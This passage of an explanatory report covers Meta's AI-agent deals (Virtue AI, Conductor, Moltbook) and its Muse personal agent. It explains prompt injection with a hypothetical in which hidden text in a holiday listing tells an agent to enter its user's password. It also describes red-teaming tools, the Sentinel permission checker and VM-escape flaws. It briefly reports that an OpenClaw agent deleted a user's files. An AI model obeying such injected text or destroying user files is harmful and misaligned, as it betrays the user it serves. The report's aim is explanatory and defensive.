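Activity had already declined by then, after peaking in the site's second week, according to *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026). Moltbook had registered 1.5 million agents within days of opening, but it added fewer than 8,000 between April 29 and June 6, when it claimed about 2.9 million. Only 7% of those had a verified owner. *When Agents Talk* (2026) identified 74 classes of malicious activity on the site and examined two spam campaigns in detail.

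Meta had told existing users that they could keep using Moltbook only temporarily, but the site was apparently still open ten months after its launch. Since Moltbook's founders joined MSL, neither they nor Meta have publicly linked them to a particular product.

As far as is publicly known, by early December 2026 no Meta product had a directory where one person's agent could find and verify another's. This somewhat weakens the idea that Meta bought Moltbook for its registry, but only nine months had passed since the purchase. A directory is also of little use until many people have agents to list in it, and Muse came out only in September.

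## Virtue AI and Conductor: agent security and coding agents

Two of Meta's later agent deals involved tools that most consumers would never see. In June 2026 Meta hired three founders of Virtue AI, a startup that tests and protects other companies' AI systems. That arrangement had ended by November, when Meta bought Conductor, whose app lets a programmer run several AI coding agents at once.

### Why agents need guarding

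Suppose Maya asks her agent to find a cottage for a week in August. The agent can read her email and has the password for her holiday booking site. One listing contains an instruction, in white letters on a white background, for any AI reading the page to type its user's password into the enquiry form. Maya would never see it, but the agent reads it along with the price and the number of bedrooms.

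This is prompt injection, the same weakness that made it dangerous that strangers could edit posts on Moltbook. A language model receives Maya's request and the text of the listing as one sequence of words. Its developers can mark which words came from Maya and train it to ignore orders from anywhere else, which works most of the time. But the model has no fixed rule for telling instructions from information, so it can still follow a cleverly worded order in the listing.

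The trick might make a chatbot give Maya a strange answer, but it could make her agent send her password to a stranger, because the agent has the password, reads text by people she doesn't know and can send messages. Blocking the agent from reading listings or filling in forms would prevent this attack, but it would also prevent the agent from booking a cottage.

Developers therefore add checks outside the model. A filter can scan the listing for hidden instructions before the model reads it. Another program can inspect each action before it happens and block the model from entering a password on any site except the one it belongs to. That would protect Maya even if the filter missed the white text.

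Such checks also stop harmless actions. If a booking takes 200 steps and a check has an independent 1% chance of wrongly blocking each one, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%. At an error rate of 0.1%, it is 18%. A looser check would interrupt Maya less often but let more attacks through, and an attacker can post as many listings as they like.

### What Virtue AI made

Four academics, Bo Li, Dawn Song, Carlos Guestrin and Sanmi Koyejo, started Virtue AI after seeing companies deploy AI with preventable security problems, according to Axios' *Virtue AI scores $30M funding to keep AI secure* (2025). One example was Air Canada, which had to honour a nonexistent bereavement discount after its chatbot told a customer about it.

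By April 2025 the company had about 20 employees and had raised $30 million in rounds led by Walden Catalyst Ventures and Lightspeed Venture Partners. Its customers included Uber and several leading AI laboratories.

Its first product, VirtueRed, automates red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it used more than 100 algorithms, which by the company's count covered more than 300 categories of risk. Some of the algorithms tested for prompt injection. VirtueRed also looked for safety rules so strict that they blocked routine requests. To test Maya's agent, a tool like this could generate thousands of false listings, hide a different instruction in each and count how often the agent obeyed.

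Virtue AI also sold guardrails, which are checks that run while a system is in use. One set stopped general AI tools from producing output that broke a company's policies or government rules, and another protected agents. By 2026 the agent guardrails covered users' requests, the model's output, the agent's calls to other software and the actions that followed, according to the company's press release, *Virtue AI announces leadership transition to drive its mission forward*. The company put the average delay from its guardrails at less than 10 milliseconds. At that speed, 200 checks would add less than two seconds to a job.

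### A hire that lasted four months at most

Li, Song and Koyejo joined MSL with other members of their team, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security*, which drew on an internal Meta post. Axios did not list Guestrin among the founders who joined. Li and Song were to report to Friedman, who runs AI products and applied research, while Koyejo was to report to Rob Fergus, who heads the research group FAIR.

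According to the internal post, Meta hired the team because it needed to keep AI "safe, reliable, and trustworthy" while shipping products to billions of people and building more capable agents. This is believable because Meta was about three months from launching Muse, which would hold people's personal data and act for them, and the team had spent years finding ways to make such systems misbehave.

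Meta did not disclose the terms, so it's unclear whether it also licensed Virtue AI's technology. Axios compared the deal with the Dreamer hire because in both cases Meta hired a team without buying the company. Virtue AI was much better placed than Dreamer to continue, because it had established products, business customers and executives who weren't going to Meta.

Virtue AI made Sohaib Shaikh, who had joined as head of sales in April, its new chief executive. Daniel Le stayed on as chief financial and operating officer. The company announced that Li and Koyejo were leaving but did not mention Song or Meta. It also claimed 600% growth in a year without specifying what had grown. Shaikh and Le's backgrounds in sales and finance may suit a company with a product to sell, but Virtue AI would still need researchers because people keep inventing new attacks on agents.

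The deal went worse for Meta. A Meta spokesperson told Semafor, "Unfortunately, the arrangement didn't work out as planned" (Gold, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, October 2, 2026). It is unclear from that statement what went wrong or whether all three founders and their colleagues left. If Song left, Meta lost its vice-president of AI research within about four months of appointing her.

The news came 24 days after Muse launched. The team may have helped prepare the agent for release, but it isn't clear how much of its work Meta used. The episode shows a weakness of hiring a team instead of buying its company. If the people leave, the buyer keeps only what they have built or taught to others, plus any technology it licensed. With Dreamer, Meta at least had a licence.

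### A chatbot for shops and a team for robots

Meta made another agent purchase the day after it launched Muse. Fischer (2026) reported in *Meta acquires Swedish AI startup Stilla.ai* on September 9 that the startup would bring its team and technology to Meta once the deal closed. Stilla, a small company founded in Stockholm in 2024, had announced $5 million in early funding in January 2026.

Meta wanted the team for Meta Business Agent, which answers customers' messages for companies on WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram and helps turn conversations into sales. Meta had launched the agent in June, according to MediaPost's *Meta Acquires Swedish AI Startup To Boost Automated Business Messaging* (2026), and said more than a million businesses were using it. At that scale, even a small team could affect Meta's revenue. The purchase had little to do with personal agents.

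In a less closely related deal, Meta completed its acquisition of Assured Robot Intelligence, which develops AI models for robots, on May 1, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Acquires Robotics AI Company to Help Build Humanoid Tech* (2026). Its team also joined MSL, to work on humanoid robots.

### How Conductor runs several agents

Conductor's app deals with the conflicts that arise as soon as a programmer starts using a second coding agent. Suppose an engineer at an online shop wants one agent to fix the checkout page and another to add gift cards. If both edit the same files, one can overwrite the other's work. One agent might also run the tests, see a failure caused by the other's half-finished change, and waste time trying to repair it.

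Conductor (2026) described its solution when it announced a funding round in March. The app makes isolated copies of the code, runs an agent in each, and lets the engineer review and merge the results. The checkout agent can then leave its copy broken for half an hour without affecting the gift-card agent.

Merging means combining the changes into the main version. Software can usually do this automatically if the agents changed different lines. If both rewrote the line that calculates the customer's total, somebody has to choose one version or combine the two.

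A merge can also break the program without triggering a warning. For example, the checkout agent might rename a function, a reusable piece of code, while the gift-card agent adds a line that uses the old name. The edits don't overlap, and each copy works by itself, but the combined program fails when it reaches that line. So the engineer has to test the merged version as well as each agent's work.

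This limits how many agents one person can use. If an agent needs 40 minutes for a job and the engineer needs another 10 to describe it and review the result, one engineer can keep only about five agents busy.

Conductor ran agents from other companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Charlie Holtz and Jackson de Campos founded it in 2024 and released the app the following July. On its recruitment page, Conductor called the app an "AI orchestrator" and predicted that programmers would become full-time managers of AI. The page listed seven people, including the founders, and put total funding at $24 million. The company also claimed to have grown tenfold since January but gave no number of users.

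### The sale and the shutdown

Meta bought Conductor outright for an undisclosed price. The news came out on November 4, and Holtz said the team would work with Friedman and Wang at MSL, according to Dina.

Conductor stopped accepting new users that day. Its hosted service, Conductor Cloud, was to stop accepting changes on November 13 and close on November 20, after which the company would begin deleting users' data. It asked users to export their work first. Subscribers would get refunds and could keep using the desktop app's paid features for free. The company promised to add new models to the app and fix serious bugs until early 2027.

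Sixteen days is short notice for a team that has built its routine around a service, though the code is fairly easy to move. Conductor's users were better informed than Dreamer's, who had no comparable public timetable when the Dreamer team left for Meta.

Holtz promised a replacement but did not describe it. "We have some big, crazy plans for the next interface," he wrote on X, and he told users to expect "something new" early in 2027.

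### Developers or Meta's own engineers

Conductor served professional programmers. Working with multiple copies of a codebase would not help a consumer who wants an agent to book a cottage, and the announcement did not suggest that Muse users would get this feature.

Meta could offer the team's work to outside developers, and Holtz's promise to existing users suggests a public product. In August, Meta had launched its own coding agent, Muse Code, which competes with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. SiliconANGLE reported that developers could also pay to use the Muse Spark model in their own software. On the day of the Conductor news, OpenAI announced that it would buy Pierre Computer Company, which makes tools for storing and managing code, so both companies were spending money on the same customers.

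Meta's own engineers would also benefit. In March, Conductor had listed Meta, Google and Amazon among the companies where dozens of engineers used its app. An agent is a large piece of software, and Meta could improve Muse faster if its engineers got more out of their coding agents. But Meta could have bought subscriptions for that. Buying the company makes more sense if Meta wants Conductor's designers to build something new, either for sale or for Meta's particular needs.

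Meta may have made the purchase for both groups. Software companies often use their own tools before selling them, and Meta already had thousands of engineers who could find faults in a new one.

### From consumer products to parts?

Manus, Moltbook and Dreamer all had public products when Meta made its deals. Virtue AI and Conductor sold tools to companies and programmers, so Meta may have moved from buying agents to buying what it needed to run them safely and build them faster. That would fit its position by June, when it had Muse Spark and was preparing to launch a personal agent. Another startup's agent would have been less useful than help with its own.

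The dates fit this account less well once LastMile AI is included. Its team joined Friedman's products and applied research group "late last year", according to LastMile AI. MSL has existed only since June 2025, so this must mean late 2025, around the time Meta bought Manus. The team had become interested in agents that run in the cloud for days, weeks or months and connect to other agents. Meta hired it to build agents for executives and office workers. Meta was therefore hiring people with experience of the underlying systems months before it hired the Dreamer team.

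Stilla is also evidence against a shift, because Meta bought it in September to improve a product that shops and their customers use directly. The earlier deals were also less focused on consumers than they look. Manus made its money from people who paid for research and data analysis, and Moltbook was a website for agents. Only Dreamer was clearly trying to give ordinary people their own agents, and much of what it had built was infrastructure, such as tools, permissions and a place for agents to run.

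That leaves two deals that support the theory, one of which failed within about four months. Conductor could just as well be a third kind of purchase, aimed at selling to developers.

Who received the new teams may explain the deals better than the products do. LastMile AI's team went to Friedman's group, Li and Song reported to Friedman, and Holtz named him first among the people he would work with. An executive who needed experienced agent builders for several projects could easily have made these deals without deciding to switch from products to parts. Meta would still have needed security specialists, and after October it had to find them elsewhere or rely on those it already employed.

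## Muse, the personal agent Meta launched in September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that people message as they would a friend. It can read their email, book travel, fill in forms and pay for things. By then Meta had bought and lost Manus, and had hired the teams behind Moltbook and Dreamer and most of the founders of Virtue AI. Any of these groups could have helped build Muse, but there is good public evidence for only one.

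### From a message to a finished task

Suppose Elena writes to Muse: "Leo turns seven on the 14th. Find him a present for under $60 and email his grandparents about the party." According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), she can send this from the Muse app, the website or a WhatsApp chat. The app connects her directly to her own virtual machine in Meta's cloud, which has a web browser and storage and can run programs.

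The software that runs the agent on this machine passes her request to Muse Spark, the language model. The model runs elsewhere, so some of Elena's data has to leave her machine. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) explains that a separate group of models inspects what goes to Muse Spark and what comes back, partly to catch prompt injection. Sheasha is a vice-president at MSL, and his account is the most detailed public description of the design.

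Muse Spark then makes a plan to check the time of the party, look for presents, buy one and write the email. Muse stores what people tell it, so if Elena mentioned a month ago that Leo was obsessed with octopuses, the plan can take that into account. Muse can also start several smaller agents at once, so one could compare toys while another drafts the email.

Muse needs Elena's calendar and email to find the time and the grandparents' addresses. She connects each service herself and decides how much access to give. For example, she can let Muse read her email but not send any. Meta worked with other companies to build the first connections, and Muse can write its own for services that have an API.

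Muse looks for the toy in its browser, which Elena can watch. If the shop requires a login, Muse can use her saved password, which the machine stores where Muse can't read it.

### What the Sentinel checks

A web page, such as a toyshop's page or a holiday listing, could contain hidden instructions that trick an agent into giving away a password. Meta's engineers therefore assumed that somebody might already be attacking Muse. They confined it to a sealed compartment of a virtual machine and kept the more sensitive data and the safety programs outside. An attacker who took full control of the compartment would not automatically control the rest of the machine.

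One of the programs outside is the Sentinel, a separate agent that controls everything Muse sends to the internet. It can allow an action, block it or ask the user. It might let Muse browse toyshops freely but ask Elena before Muse buys the octopus or sends the email. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, she can limit a permission to one task, service or transaction, or to a period of time.

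David Singleton, Dreamer's former chief executive, told Wired at the launch that the Sentinel's requests for approval go straight to the user without passing through the model. SiliconANGLE also reported his remarks. Otherwise, a hijacked model could show a user a request to approve a party invitation while it was really sending their bank statement to a stranger.

When Elena approves the purchase, Stripe's payment service Link issues a card number that works only once. Muse therefore never gets her real card details (Wheatley, 2026, *Meta debuts its 'secure by design' personal AI agent Muse*). This avoids the problem Singleton described in 2024 of getting consumers to trust an agent with a credit card. If the toy is out of stock, Muse can keep searching even after Elena closes the app. It also gives her a record of what it has done and what it plans to do.

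Deciding how often Muse should ask for approval is difficult. Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start approving without reading, so Muse carries on with low-risk tasks that the user has already authorised. But if Elena has given Muse standing permission to email the grandparents, a hidden instruction in a web page might exploit that permission. The Sentinel can easily check that she allows emails to that address, but checking that she would want this particular email is much harder.

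Some obstacles are outside Meta's control. The restaurant-booking service Resy has made clear that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios, so a user who books a table there through Muse could lose their account.

### Prices and privacy

At launch, Muse was available only to people in the United States aged 18 or over, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). It had reached Canada by late October. Muse has a free tier, and heavier users can pay $20 or $100 a month. Wang told Axios that the free tier should be enough for the vast majority of users and that the subscriptions help cover the cost of computing for the rest.

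Muse carries no advertising, and Meta promises not to share people's conversations, or the data on their virtual machines, with its advertising systems. But Meta can use people's interactions with Muse to train its models unless they opt out.

Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*, points out that the advertising promise is a policy and not a property of the system. Meta could change the policy, or an employee could break it, without overcoming a technical barrier. Singleton similarly acknowledged that access to users' data would be technically possible, although Meta's rules forbid it.

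Meta promised to release a second version, Muse Confidential VM, by the end of 2026. It would encrypt the whole machine with a key that only the user holds. Meta worked on it with Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messaging app Signal, and plans to let selected security firms audit the code. If it works as described, its users will not have to rely on Meta's rules about who may look at their data, as users of the ordinary version do.

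In *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*, Albergotti (2026) thought Muse could be many people's first experience of AI that does things for them, but asked whether they would trust Meta with intimate information. He counted 11 uses of the word "secure" in the press release.

### A fee on what people buy

Muse is expensive to give away because each user gets a machine as well as a chatbot. At Meta's Connect conference in September, Zuckerberg said Muse would be free for "a huge number of tokens" and that Meta expected to profit over time by "taking a small fee from transactions". Reece (2026), who quotes the speech in *Muse’s mission*, welcomes this as a big change for a company that makes its money from advertising. In his view, advertising makes a social network seek its users' attention, and a transaction fee avoids some of that.

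But a company that earns a fee on purchases has a reason to encourage them, and Muse makes unprompted suggestions. In a promotional image that Constantin reproduces, it mentions that Halloween is coming up and offers to order costumes. The reminder would help a busy parent, but it is also a sales pitch. If Meta earned more from some shops than from others, users would struggle to tell whether Muse had chosen the best costume or the most profitable one.

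The fee probably won't bring in much for a while. If 2.5 million people each spent $200 a month through Muse and Meta kept 1%, Meta would earn $60 million a year, which is what it took in every two or three hours in the first quarter of 2026. The usage and fee figures are guesses. Meta would also earn $60 million a year from 250,000 people paying $20 a month. The plan makes sense only if Muse becomes far more popular or people start using it for large purchases, such as holidays and cars.

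### Accounts, downloads and daily use

By October 2, Muse had been first among free iPhone apps in the United States "for some time", ahead of ChatGPT, according to *What Meta Got Right With Muse* (Polat, 2026). Chart position mostly reflects current downloads, which curiosity and Meta's marketing can both increase.

On October 21, Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, and CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) gives the same figure. That is more than 230,000 new accounts a day on average, and about one for every 30 adults in the two countries. It is also far more than the thousands of people who tried Dreamer's beta. However, the total includes anyone who signed up, used Muse once and never returned.

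The best public evidence of continued use comes from Mona Sarantakos, who leads Muse at Meta and gave her first podcast interview about it in mid-November, on Lenny's Podcast. 凤凰网's *首次专访Muse负责人* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, reports more than 10 million downloads, with about a quarter of users using Muse every day.

If that means a quarter of 10 million, about 2.5 million people were using Muse daily ten weeks after launch. This would be a good result for a new kind of product, but the account doesn't define a user, and the share would be less impressive if it excluded people who had already stopped using Muse. Opening the app also doesn't show that Muse completed a task. Because Muse can start conversations, some daily users may only be answering its messages.

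The two figures of "more than 10 million" also don't show that growth stopped in October, because one is for accounts and the other is for downloads. People can use Muse through WhatsApp or the website without downloading it.

Reviewers liked Muse but were unsure whether the interest would last. Siegler (2026), who had mocked Meta's AI efforts for months, called Muse "pretty great" in *Meta's Amusing Muse* but asked whether Meta could keep people using it. The answer depends on how many of September's users were still giving Muse work in December, and Meta has released only totals and a daily share.

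### The rush to secure Muse

Meta's promise that no user's agent can reach another's depends on the virtual machines staying separate. Many virtual machines can share one physical computer, and the software that divides the computer is supposed to stop each one from reaching the others or the computer itself. Engineers call it a VM escape when an attacker gets past that software.

*Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Meta's engineers found several ways to escape Muse's virtual machine in the weeks before launch. A source at Meta and internal documents indicated that at least one could have let an ordinary Muse user reach sensitive company databases. The problem was serious enough to reach Zuckerberg, and security teams worked nights and weekends to fix it.

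Some of the flaws were in Linux software that Meta did not write, and one was related to a weakness that became public in July. Meta's engineers repaired the flaws and restricted which parts of the company's network Muse's machines could contact, so that an escape would do less damage.

The timing is more worrying than the flaws, since testing is meant to find such problems before a launch. The work began on August 27, less than two weeks before Muse came out, and three Meta executives wrote in an internal post that it lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends", so some of it must have continued after people had started connecting their email. The source complained that Meta had rushed out "half-baked protections" to avoid a delay, and said many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable.

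That prediction comes from one anonymous person, but the executives' post independently confirms the spike in reported escapes and the hurried work. Koebler describes what an attacker could have done and does not report a break-in. He also notes that a security push before a big launch is fairly normal. Outside researchers have since found other security problems in Muse. Meta replied, "we're proud of the work we've done to make it safe, secure and private."

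Meta has been open about some of the risks. Its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* says the original version of Muse Spark was susceptible to prompt injection when it worked as an agent, as many similar models were. Meta released an improved version, Muse Spark 1.3, six days before the Muse agent. Wang said the new version would help with personal agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). Sheasha writes that Meta trained the model to watch for prompt injection but that Muse "can and will still make mistakes".

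Meta also pays outsiders to find security flaws in Muse, offering up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user and up to $300,000 for an escape that reaches Meta's own systems.

In October Meta released a stronger model, Muse Wonder, for agents that handle long jobs. Meta still recommends that a person confirm any action that can't be undone, according to *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026). Meta evidently doesn't expect better models to make this step unnecessary soon, even though they should make fewer mistakes.

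### A weekend with OpenClaw

Sarantakos traces Muse to an early 2026 message from Nat Friedman suggesting that she try OpenClaw. Her husband found a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and she spent the weekend setting up an agent on it and connecting her email, calendar and home automation. By Monday morning the agent had, with very little instruction, gone through her children's school notices and prepared a briefing on the week. She told Friedman that Meta should make something like it.

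Most people would not spend a weekend doing this, and it could go badly wrong. Summer Yue, who also works at Meta, drew wide attention when she described how an OpenClaw agent had deleted her files. Sarantakos's team decided that a consumer version would have to be much safer and easier to set up, and able to serve far more people.

Developing Muse took seven months. A handful of people first worked out what the product should be, without worrying much about security. The team then spent a long time on reliability and safety, and had to devise its own standards because existing tests of agents weren't demanding enough. Meta's staff and some outside testers tried Muse during the summer. The team had no formal project reviews, and would instead bring a new prototype to a meeting and put it on somebody's phone.

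Seven months before the launch was early February, about six weeks before Meta announced the Dreamer hire. Sheasha also writes that Meta's staff had been building and using Muse since early 2026. Meta therefore didn't need the Dreamer team to start the project. Dreamer could still have influenced the idea, because Singleton showed Dreamer to Zuckerberg and Friedman at around the same time, but nobody has said publicly whether that was before or after Sarantakos's weekend.

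### Which of the new hires worked on Muse

Singleton is the only clear link between Muse and the startups. At launch he was MSL's vice-president of engineering for consumer products, and he explained Muse's security to the press in some detail, saying "we've designed this system very deliberately". It is reasonable to conclude that he helped lead the engineering, because his job covered the product, he knew how it worked, and he had arrived in time for most of the work on reliability and security. His use of "we" is weaker evidence, since executives often say it about work that other people did.

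No comparable statement is publicly known for his co-founders, Hugo Barra and Nicholas Jitkoff. They may well have worked on Muse, since Wang wrote in March that the Dreamer team would work on agents, but he was describing a plan, which doesn't confirm that they did.

Muse Charm is a keychain-sized device with a small touchscreen and a fingerprint sensor that wakes the agent. Cool Hunting's *Slow Is Smooth* (2026) credits it to the design studio that Alan Dye and Billy Sorrentino set up at Meta, which had hired them from Apple rather than through a deal for a startup.

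Moltbook's founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, also joined MSL early enough to have worked on Muse, but no public statement connects them to it, and Muse launched without a directory like Moltbook's.

The founders of Virtue AI are a more plausible match. Axios reported that Meta hired them for agent security, and Sarantakos says her team spent a lot of time on red teaming, Virtue AI's speciality. But they arrived less than three months before the launch, when Meta's staff had been using Muse for months, so they more likely tested the design than created it. No public source shows that they did either.

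People describing who shaped Muse mostly name Meta's existing leaders. Sarantakos says Friedman was so involved that he practically was the team. She credits Wang with the models and with connecting research to the product. She says Zuckerberg told the team when it had become too absorbed in completing tasks, and made it concentrate on people's goals. As a product manager giving an interview, she has more reason to praise her bosses than to list the engineers who joined in March.

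### Muse and Dreamer, part by part

The products have much in common, but Dreamer helped people make many small apps and agents, while Muse gives each person one agent that is ready to use.

| | Dreamer | Muse |
|---|---|---|
| Main way to use it | A dashboard of apps, with an assistant called the Sidekick | A chat with one agent |
| Language model | Other companies' models | Meta's Muse Spark |
| Where the work happens | Dreamer's servers, with a temporary virtual machine for each Sidekick task | A lasting virtual machine for each user |
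| Links to other services | Tools from Dreamer and from outside programmers | Meta's connections, plus any that Muse writes |
| What checks permissions | The Sidekick, which is also the assistant | The Sentinel, which is separate from the assistant |
| Memory | A profile that all the user's agents can draw on | A memory that the user can tell Muse to edit |
| Sharing | A public gallery of agents to copy and change | None announced at launch |

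Most of the similarities don't show that one product came from the other, because memory, virtual machines and links to other services are standard parts of an agent. Polat, a product designer who has worked on consumer agents for several years, wrote that all of Muse's main components had existed for more than a year. In his view, Meta succeeded by combining them well.

The most interesting similarity between Dreamer and Muse is the permission check. Dreamer's assistant did the check itself, whereas Muse uses a separate program that the assistant can't override. Muse's arrangement looks safer because an attacker who tricks the assistant must still get past that program. Singleton's team may have learned this from running Dreamer, but any competent security engineer could also have suggested it.

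Muse can write programs and build tools for itself, so some of Dreamer's idea of homemade software survives, but users may never see those programs or tools. Meta announced no gallery and no payments to toolmakers. No public evidence shows that Meta used its licence to Dreamer's technology. If it did, it was probably for parts that users don't notice.

### Could Muse contain anything from Manus?

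Manus also resembles Muse in its use of isolated virtual machines. It ran each job on its own machine and published a description of the system in January 2026, according to Zhang (2026), in *Meta's Manus AI Reveals Sandbox Architecture Behind Autonomous Agent Tasks*. Meta owned Manus at the time and started work on Muse soon afterwards. Meta's engineers could have learned this approach from Manus directly, from the published description, or from other agents with a similar design.

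China's order to reverse the purchase gave Meta a strong reason to keep Manus's code out of Muse. As BISI reads the Chinese rules, Meta would have had to remove any such code unless Manus's new owners agreed to license it. Removing it would have been much easier before millions of people were using Muse.

None of this shows whether early versions of Muse borrowed from Manus, and Meta hasn't published a list of what it removed.

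### Who stayed

The day after the launch, Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Tulloch, one of the best-paid researchers in the industry, was leaving. He had come from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab and worked in Wang's main model laboratory. According to a person briefed on the matter, he had put off leaving until Meta launched Muse. His reasons were unclear. He wasn't part of any of the agent deals, so his departure is little evidence of how those teams were doing. It does show that even enormous pay may not keep someone for long after a big project is finished.

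Of the startup teams, Virtue AI's founders had the shortest arrangement, which had ended by October 2. Singleton was still at Meta on September 8, five and a half months after the company announced his hiring. There is no public record of whether most of the other 16 or so people from Dreamer were still there. Five months would be a short stay anyway, since shares for such employees usually take several years to vest.

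## Meta's agents compared with those of OpenAI and other rivals

Meta can be compared with its rivals by whether it has an agent that ordinary people can use, how many people use it, and how strong its language model is. In December 2025 and March 2026, Meta was behind on at least two of these measures. By December 2026, Muse, the personal agent it launched in September, had more than 10 million accounts, but Meta's best-tested model was still well behind those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

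### December 2025

OpenAI had been selling agents for almost a year. In January 2025 it gave US subscribers who paid $200 a month a preview of Operator, which used a web browser on OpenAI's servers. In July it combined Operator with its research tool to make ChatGPT agent, which worked on its own virtual computer. People on the $20 plan could also use it, for up to 40 requests a month. ChatGPT agent could plan a dinner and order the ingredients, but it mostly acted only when a user asked it to.

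Google had just introduced Gemini Agent for US subscribers to its most expensive plan. Anthropic was letting paying users try a version of Claude that worked in the Chrome browser.

Meta had a chatbot but no agent until it bought Manus on December 29. Manus's subscriptions were worth $100 million a year. If the average customer paid $30 a month, which is a guess, Manus had about 280,000 paying customers. ChatGPT's audience was far larger. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had put it at 800 million people a week that October.

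Meta's newest language model, Llama 4, was eight months old. In those eight months, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, rose from 147 for OpenAI's o3 to 154 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to data from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and a related analysis.

### March 2026

When Meta hired the Dreamer team in March, it had no personal agent of its own. China was reviewing the Manus purchase, and Dreamer's beta had only thousands of users. The Decoder described Meta at the time as trying to catch up with its competitors.

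In January Anthropic released a preview of Cowork, which let Claude work with files on a subscriber's computer. In February OpenAI hired Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, the open-source software that had made personal agents famous that winter. Altman said Steinberger would work on the next generation of personal agents, and that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and stay open source. OpenAI therefore got the person who knew OpenClaw best, but anyone, including Meta, could still copy the software.

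Meta's delayed model, Avocado, reportedly performed between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3, which scored about 145 and 154 on Epoch's scale. The first Muse Spark, released in April, scored 154, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Meta MuseSpark Earns Independent Epoch AI Validation, Outranking GPT-5.2 on Reasoning*. If that is right, Meta had matched what Google released five months earlier. But the article may be unreliable, because it also calls the score a 12% improvement on the previous frontier, which can't be right because the earlier Gemini 3 Pro also scored 154.

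### From ChatGPT Work to Dots

When Muse came out, OpenAI already offered something similar in ChatGPT Work, a mode of ChatGPT for longer jobs. Anyone who used it from a phone got a cloud server with 8 GB of memory, as Muse users do, but Reece thought no one knew about it. He also thought "Work" was a poor name for something people might use to plan a holiday.

OpenAI announced Dots on September 29, three weeks after Muse. A dot is an assistant inside ChatGPT that handles ongoing responsibilities and looks for ways to help without being asked. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices that a television its user bought a few weeks earlier now costs $300 less. The dot checks the shop's price-match policy and requests a refund once the user approves.

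Each of OpenAI's Dots agents has its own cloud computer, and at launch they all ran on GPT-6 Astra, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). Astra was OpenAI's top public model and was expensive to run all day. OpenAI offered Dots mainly to people who paid $100 a month. Altman said the feature used a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help OpenAI learn how people used it (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026).

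To lower costs, OpenAI began sending some tasks to cheaper models in November and released GPT-6.2 Sol later that month. By OpenAI's own measure, this model costs about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the harder everyday tasks, such as booking classes or ordering groceries. In outside tests reported in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score at about 15% of the cost per task.

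On December 2, OpenAI opened Dots to its $20 subscribers and to users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026).

| | Muse | Dots |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | September 8, 2026 | September 29, 2026 |
| Lowest price | Free | $100 a month at first, $20 since December 2 |
| Where | United States and Canada | Worldwide, including Europe |
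| Where it works | A virtual machine for each user | A cloud computer for each dot |
| How it pays | Single-use card numbers | ChatGPT's Wallet (US only), with the user's approval |
| Public user figures | More than 10 million accounts by October 21 | None |

It's unclear how much Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, contributed to Dots. Ortiz reports that Samir Ahmed led the work. OpenAI launched Dots a little over seven months after hiring Steinberger. Meta took seven months to develop Muse without him, so hiring him did not get OpenAI to market first.

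Muse is cheaper than Dots and appears to have more users. There is no public user figure for Dots, but it cost $100 a month until December, so it probably hadn't reached as many people by then as Muse, which is free. Dots has the wider geographic reach, and OpenAI can now offer it to everyone on ChatGPT's $20 plan without persuading them to install another app.

### Anthropic, xAI, Instinct and Google

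Anthropic released Claude Duet, its own always-on assistant, as a research preview on October 21, according to *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic therefore all introduced such agents within about six weeks. As of early December, neither Muse nor Claude Duet had reached European consumers.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has an agent too, and trouble paying for it. A November article in Fortune, to which Forlini links, reported that Musk considered the costs of xAI's Grok bot service unsustainably high. Forlini also names the startup Instinct as a rival to both Muse and Dots. A small company that has to rent its models would find it difficult to match Meta's free tier for long.

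Google had an agent in its Gemini app before Meta had one. Many people also already keep their email and calendar with Google, so it wouldn't have to ask them to connect another company's service. But neither Forlini nor Faisal mentions a Google product among Muse's direct competitors. This is weak evidence about what Google offers, but it suggests that Google wasn't leading in agents in the autumn of 2026.

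### How strong are Meta's models?

Meta said in early September that it had caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI (Wheatley, 2026, *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI*). It had just released Muse Spark 1.3.

This was roughly half true. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, gave Muse Spark 1.3 a score of 61 on its Intelligence Index, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 66. Meta had improved quickly from the July version of Muse Spark, which scored 53 on the same scale.

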